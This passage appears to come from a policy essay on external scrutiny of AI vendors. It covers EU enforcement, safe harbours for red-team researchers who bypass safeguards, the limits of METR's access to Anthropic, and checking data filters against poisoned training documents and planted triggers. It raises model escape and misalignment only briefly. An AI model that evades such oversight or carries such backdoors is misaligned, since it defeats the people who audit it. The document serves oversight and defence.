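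The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to show how it will use them. It may rarely need a formal order, because the Act lets officials start a structured dialogue with the vendor first, and the threat of a fine may be enough to get an answer. However, the Act's duties apply to models that companies place on the European market, so they may not cover a system like Model 2, which a company uses only for its own work.

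Article 92 is valuable to the insurer mainly as a deterrent. A customer cannot invoke it, but a vendor that sends false documentation to a regulator now has to consider that an expert may test the model.

### Researchers without an invitation

Most people who find flaws in AI products have no agreement with the vendor. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) argues that vendors' terms of use discourage this work. The terms often forbid methods that researchers need, such as trying to bypass a model's safeguards. Researchers who do this in good faith may lose their accounts or face legal action.

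Longpre and colleagues ask vendors to offer researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one would commit a vendor not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. The technical one would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. Some vendors already run access programmes, but a company that chooses who gets in can favour friendly researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies could choose instead, or that researchers could appeal against a suspension.

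A promise of this kind makes the vendor somewhat less secure, since a criminal can claim to be a researcher. Reporting rules reduce the problem, because anyone who secretly sells an attack has clearly broken them. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours to depend on good practice for the same reason, and warn that people harmed by a careless test should not be left with nobody to hold liable. The AISI incident shows that even professionals can cause such harm.

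*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a shared system for sending reports to every company that may be affected. The shared system matters because models from different vendors often have the same weakness, so a researcher who tells only one company about a successful attack prompt may leave the others exposed.

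Safe harbours widen the range of people who look for flaws, but uninvited researchers still have only black-box access and cannot test Model 2 at all.

### Who pays, who picks the evidence and who may publish

Invited reviewers get more access than other outsiders in exchange for accepting the vendor's conditions. The conditions Anthropic sets for METR have varied considerably within a few months.

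| Work by METR in 2026 | Evidence | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| September: Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | Mostly information from Anthropic, plus a few tests of METR's own | Could review and edit the text, which METR then approved |
| October: misalignment section | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact, and did neither |
| November: research acceleration | The private risk report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the most informative evidence |

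Money is the smallest problem with METR's (2026) September evaluation. METR worked under an unpaid agreement, so it had no fee to lose by being critical. An auditor that depends on fees from the companies it examines has a reason to be lenient, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

The company's control over the evidence is harder to avoid. For the September evaluation, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR had ten business days of API access for its own tests. A company could choose flattering material without lying, and METR would have had difficulty noticing.

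Anthropic has since given reviewers more freedom. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff began using the company's internal tools in October, with nearly the same permissions as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic also provides them with computers and desks, and cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Reviewers who can search a company's systems themselves depend much less on what managers decide to show them. By the standards of Brundage and colleagues, this looks like a step from AAL-1 towards AAL-2.

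In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors METR would probably have to withdraw, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke its access at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks, but Gyges objects that METR has no comparable authority.

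Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor over a critical report, while Anthropic could end METR's access and face nothing worse than bad publicity. The criticism of METR's independence is less convincing, because METR has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate more than once, suggested that the company had missed its own warning threshold, and told readers how much the company had redacted. But friendly reviewers can have blind spots, and nobody knows what a hostile team would have found in the same files.

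Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "auditing" is premature because companies rarely make standard claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A reviewer's verdict therefore rests largely on judgement. If the evidence stays secret, other experts can't challenge the verdict or learn from it, and the field can't develop proper standards.

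Her argument applies fully to the November assessment, in which even the people who saw the evidence were unsure how to read it. It is weaker for simple facts, because a reviewer could confirm that a vendor ran a certain filter, or count the answers to a survey, without publishing the filter or the answers. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. They also propose standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a body that can revoke bad auditors' accreditation.

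Better auditors would still have to ask the right questions, because the reviews so far have concentrated on catastrophes, and few of their findings would help an insurer choose a model for handling claims. Anthropic argues in its risk report that the danger from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. That is relevant to planted triggers, but an ordinary poisoned document that corrupts advice about repair bills is much less serious than a catastrophe. To check the vendor's filters, the insurer would need a narrower review, in which somebody with access to the data pipeline slips in a few hundred harmless marked documents and counts how many reach the training set.
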